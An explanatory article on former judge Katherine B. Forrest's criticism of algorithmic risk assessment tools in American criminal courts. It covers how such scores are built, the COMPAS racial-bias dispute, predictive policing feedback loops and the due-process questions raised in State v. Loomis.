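# Katherine B. Forrest on algorithmic bias, transparency and due process in criminal courts

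## Who is Katherine Forrest, and what are the tools she criticises?

Katherine B. Forrest is an American lawyer and former federal trial judge who writes and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) in the courts. She criticises risk assessment tools, which are procedures, usually software, that use facts about a person to score how likely they are to be rearrested, commit violence or miss court. Judges in many American courts see these scores when they decide on bail or choose a sentence. Forrest argues that judges and defendants often cannot find out how a tool produced a score, so they cannot tell how far to trust it.

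### Career

Forrest spent 20 years at the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, where she litigated some of the first large internet copyright cases, according to *Katherine Forrest ’86 on Her Time as a Federal Judge*, an undated alumni interview in The Wesleyan Argus. After working in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, she became a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court whose territory includes Manhattan. She served from October 2011 until she resigned in September 2018, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Forrest, Katherine Bolan*, the official record of her service. She presided over 104 trials in that time.

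Sentencing is the part of a judge's work that bears most on Forrest's later writing. Federal law requires a sentencing judge to consider the need to protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, so the judge has to make some guess about what the defendant will do. Jed Rakoff, whose seat on the court Forrest had filled, reviewed her 2021 book *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner* in The New York Review of Books. He recalls that she had a reputation as a tough sentencer. She admits in the book, he reports, that she based sentences partly on her own estimate of the chance of reoffending, and that she still does not know whether those estimates were right. Rakoff adds that it is mostly state courts that use the scoring software. The federal system has its own tool, which it uses for limited purposes such as deciding whom to watch closely on probation. So as a judge Forrest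 had long practice at predicting reoffending, but probably much less at working with a commercial score.

She went back to Cravath in 2018. LEADERS's *Transformative Work in the Technology Sector* dates her move to Paul, Weiss, another large New York firm, to January 2023. Her current profile, Paul, Weiss' *Katherine B. Forrest*, lists her as vice chair of the firm and co-chair of its Global Artificial Intelligence Group, which advises clients on AI regulation and legal exposure. She also co-teaches a course on quantitative methods at New York University School of Law and has lectured on AI to New York's state judges and for the National Judicial College, which trains judges from around the country.

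The same profile calls her co-chair of an AI initiative in the New Jersey courts, but a roster that the New Jersey Supreme Court (2023) issued that September lists her as vice-chair and Glenn Grant, the administrative director of the state's courts, as chair. Her title may have changed since. The committee's job is much wider than risk scores. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Convenes Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts* (2023), its 31 members would examine the legal and ethical implications of AI for court operations and the practice of law.

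### What she has said, and where

Forrest came to AI through copyright. She told the New York State Bar Association's interviewer that her interest grew out of early work for music-industry clients, and that she first commented publicly on AI in a 2017 address to the Copyright Society, when she was still a judge. Her statements on criminal justice came later. Besides the 2021 book, they include frequent lectures and regular pieces on AI and justice for the New York Law Journal, according to the author note in *Is Justice Real When “Reality” is Not?*, her book on virtual worlds. The list below leaves out the 2021 book and most of the lectures. Its items are not equally good evidence of her views, since a signed article is a better guide than a few sentences in an edited television programme.

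- Undated, but from her second spell at Cravath, so between September 2018 and January 2023: a signed article, Forrest's *Could Machines Do Criminal Justice Better?* It contains her definition of AI and her most detailed account of how designers build the tools.
- September 2019: a webcast on constitutional issues.
- February 2020: a dinner talk at a California college. The notice for it, Claremont McKenna College's *When Machines can be Judge, Jury, and Executioner* (2020), sets out the questions she meant to raise, among them which theory of justice people are teaching the machines and who chose it.
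- October 2022: an interview for the American public television series NOVA, which used several short clips of it in NOVA's *Computers v. Crime*.
- January 2024: a question-and-answer interview with the state bar association, Benjamin (2024), *A Conversation With Technology Expert and former Judge Katherine B. Forrest*. Two of the answers deal with bias in data and with what a human judge must keep.
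- July 2024: a solo episode of her firm's podcast, Paul, Weiss' *Accuracy vs. Fairness in AI* (2024). Her worked example is an application for a credit card, so what she says there applies to criminal courts only by analogy.
- January 2026: an expert Q&A in a legal magazine, "Judicial Use of AI: Ethical Issues". Its subject is judges' own use of AI. The firm's notice, Paul, Weiss' *Katherine Forrest Discusses AI in the Justice System* (2026), summarises it as a warning to take precautions against inaccuracy, bias and overreliance.

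Her article "The Holographic Judge" won a Burton Award for legal writing in 2020. Her August 2023 column in the New York Law Journal is about how AI will affect lawyers' work, not about risk scores. Her firm, Paul, Weiss, summarised it in *Katherine Forrest Discusses the Implications of AI for the Legal Profession* (2023).

Forrest presents no data of her own in the article, the bar interview or the podcast. She reasons from how people build the tools, so it helps to go step by step through how one is built.

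### How a risk score is built

A hypothetical county wants to give its judges a score at sentencing. The designers must first choose an outcome to predict. The judges care about recidivism, meaning whether the person will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of every crime. Arrests are recorded, so the designers instead predict whether the person will be arrested again within two years of release.

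Then they choose the inputs, the facts the tool will count. They pick three that the county already has on file: age, number of earlier arrests, and whether the person has ever missed a court date.

The next job is to find the weights, that is, how much each fact should move the score. For this they need a data set of past cases, and they pull the files of 1,000 people whom the county released long enough ago for the two years to have run out. They fit a regression, a statistical method that estimates how far each fact shifts the outcome when the other facts stay the same. Suppose it gives the following result. People aged 25 or over, with no earlier arrests and no missed court dates, had a 20% chance of a new arrest. Being under 25 added 20 percentage points to that. One or two earlier arrests added 10, three or more added 30, and a missed court date added 10. To make this usable on paper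 the designers allot one point for every 10 percentage points:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2 |
| One or two earlier arrests | 1 |
| Three or more earlier arrests | 3 |
| Has missed a court date | 1 |

A person's score is the sum, from 0 to 6, and the estimated chance of a new arrest is 20% plus 10% for each point. (Real designers often fit a curve instead of a straight line, so that no estimate can exceed 100%.) Last, the designers divide the scale into bands: 0 or 1 is low risk, 2 or 3 is medium, and 4 or more is high.

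Two men come up for sentencing. The first is 22, has one earlier arrest and has never missed court. He gets 2 + 1 = 3 points, which is medium risk and an estimated chance of 50%. The second is 41, with four earlier arrests and one missed court date. He gets 3 + 1 = 4 points, which is high risk and an estimated chance of 60%. The judge sees "medium" for one man and "high" for the other, though their estimated chances differ by 10 percentage points. By the model's estimate, about 40 of every 100 people with the second man's score will go two years without a new arrest, though all of them are labelled "high". If the county lowered the threshold for "high" from 4 points to 3, the younger man would become high risk too, with no change in him or the data. Statistics alone can't settle where the threshold should be, because someone has to decide how many wrong labels of each kind the county will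 accept.

In her article, Forrest asks who chooses the inputs. She answers that the company that designs and licenses the software picks the person who does, and that no national or regional standard requires that person to know any criminology or psychology. She also asks why the designers give one input more weight than another. Finally, she points out that a data set records only "what happened somewhere at a particular moment in time", which in the example means one county in the years before the tool existed.

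Forrest asks who decided that a factor should count for 10% and not 55%, as if someone had chosen the weights. This is slightly inaccurate for a tool like the invented one, where a regression calculates the weights after the designers choose the outcome, the inputs and the past cases. People still make choices, but most of them come before the regression. One of the largest is the choice of outcome, which her article hardly discusses.

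### From checklists to COMPAS

Many real tools are not much more elaborate than this. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and history of misconduct, along with other factors, to produce separate scores for conviction of any new crime, conviction of a new violent crime, and failure to appear in court. A framework then turns the scores into recommended conditions of release, which the judge is free to ignore.

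A simple tool need not be much less effective. Brookings also reports a simulation by Jung and colleagues of a checklist with only two inputs, age and the number of earlier failures to appear. In the jurisdiction they studied, some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90%. These judges did not use the checklist, but the simulation suggests that if they had, they would have detained 30% fewer people with no matching rise in misconduct before trial.

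Most of the public argument centres on COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company that now trades as Equivant, makes the tool and sells it to courts and corrections agencies. COMPAS draws partly on the defendant's answers to a questionnaire and may use up to 137 features, according to research cited by Rakoff. *Beyond Intent*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, says COMPAS works mainly through standard regression models, with some machine learning, meaning software that adjusts its own workings to patterns in data. The company treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica said the tool was racially biased, which other researchers dispute. The same year, in State v. Loomis, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing.

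Forrest's article is a poor guide to how the tools in use treat race. She lists race among the inputs that a recidivism tool may have, and wonders whether it counts for 1% or 99%. According to *Beyond Intent*, the tools do not use race as an explicit factor, but they do use facts that tend to correlate with it, such as neighbourhood features or a family's criminal record. There is still reason to worry about race, but the concern is with these related facts, not with a weight that a programmer has given to race itself. Forrest described the problem better in the NOVA programme, where she started from the higher rate at which police have historically arrested Black men.

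### Where in a criminal case the tools appear

Forrest's article follows a criminal case from investigation to sentencing. Investigators use AI to match a face in grainy camera footage, pick out a voice on a recording, map who knows whom, or trace money in a laundering inquiry. Before trial, a tool scores how likely the arrested person is to comply with the conditions of release. During the trial, lawyers use software to find documents. At sentencing, a tool predicts violence or recidivism. Only the scores before trial and at sentencing come from risk assessment tools in the sense used here. Someone can check a face match against an alibi because it concerns who was at a place in the past, but nobody can check a forecast on the day of the sentence.

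She gave NOVA an overlapping list: decisions before trial, sentencing, housing (which she did not explain further) and, "importantly", plea bargaining, in which a defendant agrees to plead guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Her emphasis on plea bargaining makes sense, because if a prosecutor or defence lawyer has a high score in mind when they negotiate, it may affect the outcome before a judge has to address it in open court. She did not say how often this happens. The pretrial stage matters because it affects so many people. Alison Shames, whom NOVA also interviewed, says about 70% of people in jail are awaiting trial. Brookings adds probation and parole to the stages at which officials use the tools.

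Estimates of how widely risk assessment tools are used vary. NOVA puts the number at more than 60 jurisdictions. The Appeal, a news site on criminal justice, wrote soon after Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018 that nearly every state and the federal system had adopted risk assessment "in some form". The estimates may differ because that phrase can cover anything from one county's bail checklist to a statewide sentencing tool.

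### Her definition of AI

Forrest calls all of this AI, which she defines as a "non-nature based intelligence resident in software". The purpose of the software is to learn, make rational decisions and solve problems. She defines intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it to a problem. Unlike software that only carries out its instructions, she says, an AI system starts from its instructions and goes beyond them, learning as it does so.

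Many risk assessment tools fail that test. Once the designers of the invented county's scoresheet have fixed the points, a clerk could add them up by hand. The method is the same for every defendant, and the scoresheet learns nothing from any of them. *Beyond Intent* says that the tools common in sentencing are technologically simple and that most resemble automated checklists. COMPAS comes closer to passing the test because it has an element of machine learning.

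The line Forrest draws depends on whether software goes beyond its instructions, and a fixed checklist does not. The looser usage still has some justification, because fitting weights to past cases is a kind of learning, even if it happens only once. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told NOVA that machine learning does exactly what linear regression does, which is to predict from the situation at the start. Forrest herself accepts that a good part of "what we call 'AI'" is algorithms working on large data sets.

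Her questions about inputs, weights and data sets apply to a pencil-and-paper checklist as much as to a neural network. The label matters more for the phrase "black box", which she used on NOVA for tools whose workings defendants cannot see. Some software is so complex that even its makers cannot follow how it reaches a result, and disclosure alone would not make its workings clear. A points table like the county's fits on a single page, so if a defendant cannot see it, somebody has decided to withhold it.

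## Why does she think these tools can be inaccurate and biased?

Publishing the invented county's points table would remove one of Forrest's complaints, but she would still doubt the scores because of what goes into the tool. Her argument is spread over her article, the NOVA programme and the 2024 bar interview. Companies choose the inputs and weights under no common standard. The data sets record arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. Data from one place or period may not fit another, and several inputs may count the same disadvantage more than once. Her point about arrests is the strongest, and her point about double counting is the weakest.

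### Who checks the inputs

Forrest writes that each company is free to vet its software however it likes, so a court cannot easily tell whether an input has any proven link with reoffending. A young programmer with a computer science degree might have chosen the inputs arbitrarily.

That criticism is unfair to the best-known tools. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, one of the most widely used in the world, grew out of decades of work in clinical psychology and criminology, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that the designers of COMPAS started from that tool. Her complaint about vetting is better supported. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh's 2013 survey of 19 American tools. For most of the tools, only one or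 two US studies had checked whether the predictions came true, and the tools' own developers had often run those studies.

### What an arrest record measures

Suppose two areas each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom (20%) commit a crime within two years. Police patrol the first area heavily and arrest 100 of the offenders there, but they arrest only 50 in the second. A designer who has only the arrest records sees a risk of 10% in the first area and 5% in the second. A tool fitted to those records will rate people in the first area as twice as risky, though they are no more likely to offend.

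More data would not help, because even with a million residents in each area, the rates would still be 10% and 5%. Researchers usually test a tool by comparing its scores with later arrests, but this would not reveal the mistake either, because the later arrests will match the scores if policing stays the same. The inputs can also be distorted, because someone in the first area who has offended as often as someone in the second will tend to have a longer arrest record, and so will get more points for earlier arrests.

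Forrest argues that a tool built on biased arrests may perpetuate the bias. If police arrest young Black men at a disproportionate rate, she told Benjamin, "that pattern floats to the top". The size of this effect in real data is hard to measure because nobody has a full record of crime to compare with the arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missing court. Forrest's argument is therefore stronger for recidivism scores than for failure-to-appear scores, a distinction she does not draw in her article.

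### Other places and other years

Forrest writes that a data set may come from a single community, or from an area with a temporary problem that later turned out to be abnormal. In the bar interview, her example was stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping people in the street and searching them, which she says led to the over-arrest of people of color. Data that is eight or nine years old might date from that era. She was talking about generative AI, which produces text. The courts' risk tools are not generative AI, but old data causes the same problem in a regression.

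Her other example is marijuana, which some states have decriminalised. The 41-year-old from the invented county was rated high risk with 4 points. If two of his four earlier arrests were for marijuana possession, and the county stopped counting them without changing its points table, he would get 1 point for earlier arrests instead of 3. His total would fall to 2, which is medium risk, and his estimated chance of a new arrest would drop from 60% to 40%.

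Forrest objects that the company designing the software may decide by default how to treat old possession arrests. She does not say that the county should ignore them, and she notes that some judges would hold that a man who broke the law as it stood at the time still broke the law. Data could show whether an old possession arrest still helps to predict new arrests, but not whether it should count against him.

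According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, existing studies cannot establish with confidence how a tool would perform outside the setting in which researchers tested it. The studies therefore neither confirm nor rule out Forrest's worry that a tool may not work well elsewhere.

She mentioned to Benjamin that one possible remedy is to build synthetic data sets from idealised data. This would be easy in the example of the two areas, since the true rate is 20% in both. Real designers do not know the true rates, so they would have to decide how far the recorded data differ from the ideal.

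### Race, proxies and double counting

Most current tools leave race out, so Forrest's argument has to rely on proxies, which are facts that tend to correlate with race. In UVA Law's *Artificial-Intelligence-panel*, the transcript of a discussion that Rakoff moderated, the law professor Jessica Eaglin says that tools did count race until about 1974. She gives age at first arrest as an example of a proxy, because it depends on how police treat a neighbourhood. The computer scientist Hany Farid made the same point to NOVA about the number of prior convictions. COMPAS also includes questions about whether defendants' parents have ever been in jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs.

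Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so even age carries some information about race. A designer who removed every input correlated with race would have little left to predict with.

Leaving out a trait also doesn't always make a tool fairer. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women did, so the same label overstated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Forrest asks in her article whether the weights should vary by gender, and these figures suggest that sometimes they should. The law professor Deborah Hellman told the UVA Law panel that openly taking race into account might likewise make a tool more accurate and fairer. Most designers believe the law forbids this,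 but she thinks the law is less clear than they suppose.

Forrest also warns that if race, education and poverty are correlated in a community, using them as separate inputs may produce "modelling error". Correlation alone does not cause this error. Suppose that people without a school diploma have a rearrest rate 10 percentage points higher than others, that unemployed people do too, and that the two groups are nearly all the same people. A designer who looked up each fact separately and added 10 points for each would add 20 points when the correct number was 10. A regression avoids this by estimating the effect of each fact while holding the other fixed. It might split the 10 points into 6 and 4, or 9 and 1. The split would be unreliable, so nobody should conclude much from either weight, but the total would be about right.

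Double counting is therefore mainly a danger in tools whose designers set the points by hand. In a fitted tool, the arrest record is again the bigger worry, because heavy policing of poor areas could account for some of those 10 points.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

The best-known evidence of racial bias in COMPAS comes from a 2016 analysis by ProPublica. It used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or higher (the medium and high bands) as a prediction of reoffending.

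| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The second row gives the false positive rates, and the gap between them made the news. A higher-risk rating went to 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. At the false positive rate for white defendants, the number would have been about 420.

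Northpointe replied that ProPublica had not accounted for the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. It argued that COMPAS was fair because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Humerick (2020) points out in *Reprogramming Fairness* that the company did not dispute the error rates. The two sides accepted much the same figures but disagreed about which row of the table measures fairness.

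According to Rakoff's review in The New York Review of Books, Forrest writes in her book that programs such as COMPAS are "materially worse" at predicting for Black defendants. In the Broward data, the overall difference in accuracy is small, and the racial difference is mainly in whether the errors overestimate or underestimate risk. ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS was right about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white ones. On a separate measure, it ranked people by risk almost equally well in both groups. Rakoff also writes that most of the errors are false predictions of reoffending, but ProPublica counted 1,282 of those and 1,216 failures to predict it.

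### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In each group, the tool labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend. It then wrongly labels 40% of the non-reoffenders in the first group high-risk, compared with about 17% in the second.

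| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The general formula is:

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is how often the high-risk label is right, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The FPR is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. Only the first term differs between the groups, and it depends on the base rate alone.

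If the designers required a 40% false positive rate in both groups and the tool still caught 60% of reoffenders, it would label 180 reoffenders and 280 other people in group B high risk. The label would then be right only 39% of the time in that group. A judge would have to know which group a defendant belonged to in order to know how likely a "high risk" defendant was to reoffend, which is a good argument for Northpointe's measure.

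The argument for ProPublica's measure starts with the people harmed by the tool's mistakes. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives defendants rated high-risk the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences were two years apart and the error rates matched Broward's, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants.

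Hellman leans towards error rates over predictive parity as a measure of fairness. She told the UVA Law panel that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is generally about what we should do. She regards unequal error rates as a sign of unfairness, not proof of it.

Forrest's point about arrests complicates both positions, because the base rates of 51% and 39% are rates of rearrest. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, part of the gap comes from policing, and more of the white defendants in the "did not reoffend" row did in fact commit crimes. Northpointe and ProPublica both treated arrest records as an accurate measure of reoffending, so neither tested her argument.

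### Her account of accuracy against fairness

Forrest discussed the conflict in a podcast of 3 July 2024, which her firm, Paul, Weiss, named after it. Her example is a tool trained on old loan files to predict which credit card applicants are likely to pay their debts. Forrest explains that the tool has no information beyond its data set. If the files are several years old, or do not reflect the mix of men and women or of racial groups who apply now, the tool may work as designed and still produce unfair results. She warns that regulators will not accept accuracy as an excuse.

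The conflict Forrest describes comes from defects in the data, so better data would ease it, whereas Chouldechova's arises even with perfect data if the base rates really differ and the predictions are imperfect. Forrest also uses "accurate" to mean faithful to the data set. In the example of the two areas, a tool that gave risks of 10% and 5% would be accurate in that sense but wrong about who offends. Correcting it would involve no trade-off, because the tool would become both fairer and more accurate about crime.

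She recommends examining the data set closely and using methods that developers apply before and after they build a model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that developers can remove correlations with race beforehand, add a fairness condition while fitting the model, or correct the results afterwards. Someone still has to decide which kind of fairness to aim for, and Forrest does not say in the podcast which she would choose. She also hopes for help from interpretability research, which tries to trace how a neural network arrives at a prediction, though this would do little for a simple checklist.

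### How well the tools predict

Any judgment of a tool's accuracy depends on what it is compared with. Henderson (2022), in *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner (Book Review)*, agrees with much of Forrest's case but objects to measuring algorithms against an ideal, because the practical alternative is a human judge, who is also biased and whose reasoning is even harder to inspect.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The descriptions gave age, sex and criminal record but not race. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid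 also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only age and criminal history.

The result, which critics of COMPAS emphasized, probably overstates the participants' ability. They learned immediately whether each answer was right, so they could adjust as they went, which a judge cannot do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. The finding about the two-input formula does not depend on the feedback, and it suggests that the long COMPAS questionnaire adds little accuracy. The participants' mistakes also followed the racial pattern that ProPublica had found, though nobody had told them anyone's race. Farid attributes this to criminal records serving as a proxy for race.

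More recent evidence suggests that the tools predict reoffending much better than chance, but far from perfectly. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. A tool with an AUC of 0.64 gives the non-reoffender the higher score in about 36 of every 100 such pairs. For nine sentencing tools, they report AUCs of 0.42 to 0.82, or 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

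A tool can rank people well by risk and still give the wrong percentages, for instance by doubling everyone's estimated risk. Researchers can check for this by comparing the predicted rates with the actual ones, but the review found that very few studies do so.

The review cites a survey of 11 studies of pretrial tools. In most of the studies, the tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, but three found weaker prediction for defendants of color. The survey measured fairness by predictive parity, Northpointe's measure, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that comparing error rates might have given a different result. Most such studies also count rearrests or new convictions, so they are open to Forrest's objection about policing.

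### The same problem in policing

The clearest demonstration of that objection comes from other researchers' work on police software. PredPol predicts where crime will happen from the type, place and time of past crimes. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated actual drug use across the city from a national health survey.

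Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. The algorithm repeatedly selected areas that were already over-represented in police records. It would have directed police towards Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same.

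Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop. They assumed police sent to a location would find 20% more crime there, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum calls this a vicious cycle, in which police go where the records show crime and their presence produces more records.

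The study has limits. It assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, and its 20% figure is also an assumption. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions that any police force had received. Drug offences also suit the argument better than burglaries do, because police find many drug offences by looking for them, whereas victims report burglaries. PredPol defended its algorithm by saying that it uses no race data, but the Oakland result did not depend on race data.

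A court's scoresheet is not updated every day, so the feedback loop would be slower there. It could still occur if designers refitted the tool to new arrests and police or probation officers watched people with high scores more closely.

Chicago's police used a Strategic Subject List that scored people instead of places. It estimated who would become a "party to violence", as a shooter or a victim, from each person's history of arrests and victimisation and the histories of people arrested with them or with their associates. In late 2013, when the list had about 400 people on it, a police commander visited one of them, Robert McDaniel, to warn him. He was a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record. According to NOVA, the list eventually included about 400,000 people, 77% of whom were Black or Hispanic.

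The city's inspector general found the scores unreliable, the RAND Corporation found that the program had no effect on homicides or victimisation, and Chicago shut it down. The police had drawn on social network research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had meant it to identify people in danger of being shot. He told NOVA that the fault was in the decision to treat possible victims as offenders, and not necessarily in the statistical model.

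## What should judges and defendants be able to find out about a tool?

Chicago's inspector general could examine the Strategic Subject List, but a defendant with a high COMPAS score can find out much less about the tool because Northpointe keeps the formula secret. Forrest objects to the secrecy, though she proposes no legal rule to end it. In the leading case, State v. Loomis, Wisconsin's highest court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score even though neither the judge nor the defendant can see how the tool produced it.

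### The case of Eric Loomis

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) sets out the facts in the court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The state charged Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said he had driven the car during the shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still take them into account at sentencing.

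The judge also received a presentence report, a background document for sentencing, with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor still cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and the risk tools. He said the tools suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

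The opinion records consecutive sentences of four years for fleeing and seven for the vehicle offence, each split between prison and supervision outside it. They total 11 years, with six in prison and five under supervision, against a maximum of 17 and a half. In The New York Review of Books, Rakoff gives the sentence as six years of imprisonment, which is right for the time in prison but leaves out the supervision.

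Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He wanted to know how COMPAS weighed its factors and turned them into scores, and he argued that Horne's use of the assessment had violated due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from checking its accuracy.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS relied on data about groups.
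- COMPAS took gender into account.

Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On accuracy, Bradley agreed that defendants have a right to check the information in a presentence report, but Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions about him with the answers, including a count of 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. On the second argument, Bradley held that a sentence is still individual if the score is only one factor among several. On the third, she held that counting gender made the scores more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not proved Horne relied on gender.

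Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed the tool treated gender as a risk factor. The state believed it scored men and women the same way, then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court ruled without finding out who was right.

Bradley's answer on accuracy only partly deals with mistakes about the person, and it doesn't deal with mistakes in the tool. The invented county rated its 41-year-old high risk because he had four earlier arrests (3 points) and a missed court date (1 point). Suppose one of the arrests was another man's, and he did attend the hearing. Correcting the arrest wouldn't change his score, because three arrests earn the same 3 points as four. Correcting the court date would lower his score to 3 points, which is medium risk. A lawyer with time to check only one record would need the points table to know which one to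 choose. The lawyer would also need it to argue that the county gives arrests too much weight.

### The limits and the written warning

The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers a score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, Bradley wrote, scores can help judges divert low-risk people from prison and set the conditions of supervision. But using a score to help divert someone from prison seems to involve using it to help decide whether to imprison them.

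Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and should also warn the judge that:

- trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk;
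- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of how well it works for Wisconsin's population;
- its makers designed it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Horne had seen none of these five warnings when he sentenced Loomis. The court upheld the sentence because Horne later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Bradley concluded that Horne had given the score "little or no weight".

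The Harvard Law Review's comment on *State v. Loomis* argues that the warnings will do little. The warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without indicating how serious they are, so a judge cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. Most judges also lack the knowledge to evaluate such a tool, and many official bodies encourage them to use one. The comment suggests excluding tools whose makers keep the method secret, or limiting their use until more studies are done. The first objection is persuasive, because a judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race learns less than one who sees the false positive rates for each group.

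Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but she admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, and the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake. She would also have required any judge who considers a score to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. A judge could hardly do that without some of the information Loomis wanted.

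### What Forrest asks for

Forrest's article gives the case one paragraph, which differs from the opinion in several ways. She writes that the trial court refused Loomis's application for insight into the software and that he challenged the refusal. Bradley writes that Loomis challenged the use of the score and asked for a new sentence. Forrest also writes that the high court relied on his access to a pamphlet describing the inputs. Bradley cited a guide by Northpointe, but she relied at least as much on the 21 questions and answers. The largest difference is that Forrest leaves out the ruling's limits and warnings, which makes it seem more permissive than it was.

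Forrest told NOVA that many defendants have had difficulty learning which data set a tool used to assess them, which inputs it used and how it weighted those inputs. This complaint about transparency implies that defendants should have the information. In her article she goes further, but only by raising questions she expects defendants to ask.

| What a defendant might ask | How Forrest raises it | Answer for the invented county |
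|---|---|---|
| Which data set? | Complaint | 1,000 people it had released, followed for two years |
| Which inputs? | Complaint | Age, earlier arrests, missed court dates |
| How did the tool weight them? | Complaint | The points table |
| Who chose the inputs and weights, and why? | Question | The designers chose facts already on file, and a regression set the weights |
| Should the weights change with region, age or gender? | Question | Nobody knows without comparing predictions with results in each group |

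Forrest writes that there are "serious issues lurking in the answers", but she does not say which answers would make a score unlawful or whether a court should exclude a score when the company refuses to answer. Two of her questions, about gender and region, came up in Loomis.

Her list also omits some things a defendant would want to know: what outcome the tool predicts, where the designers set the threshold for "high risk", and how often people with the same score reoffended.

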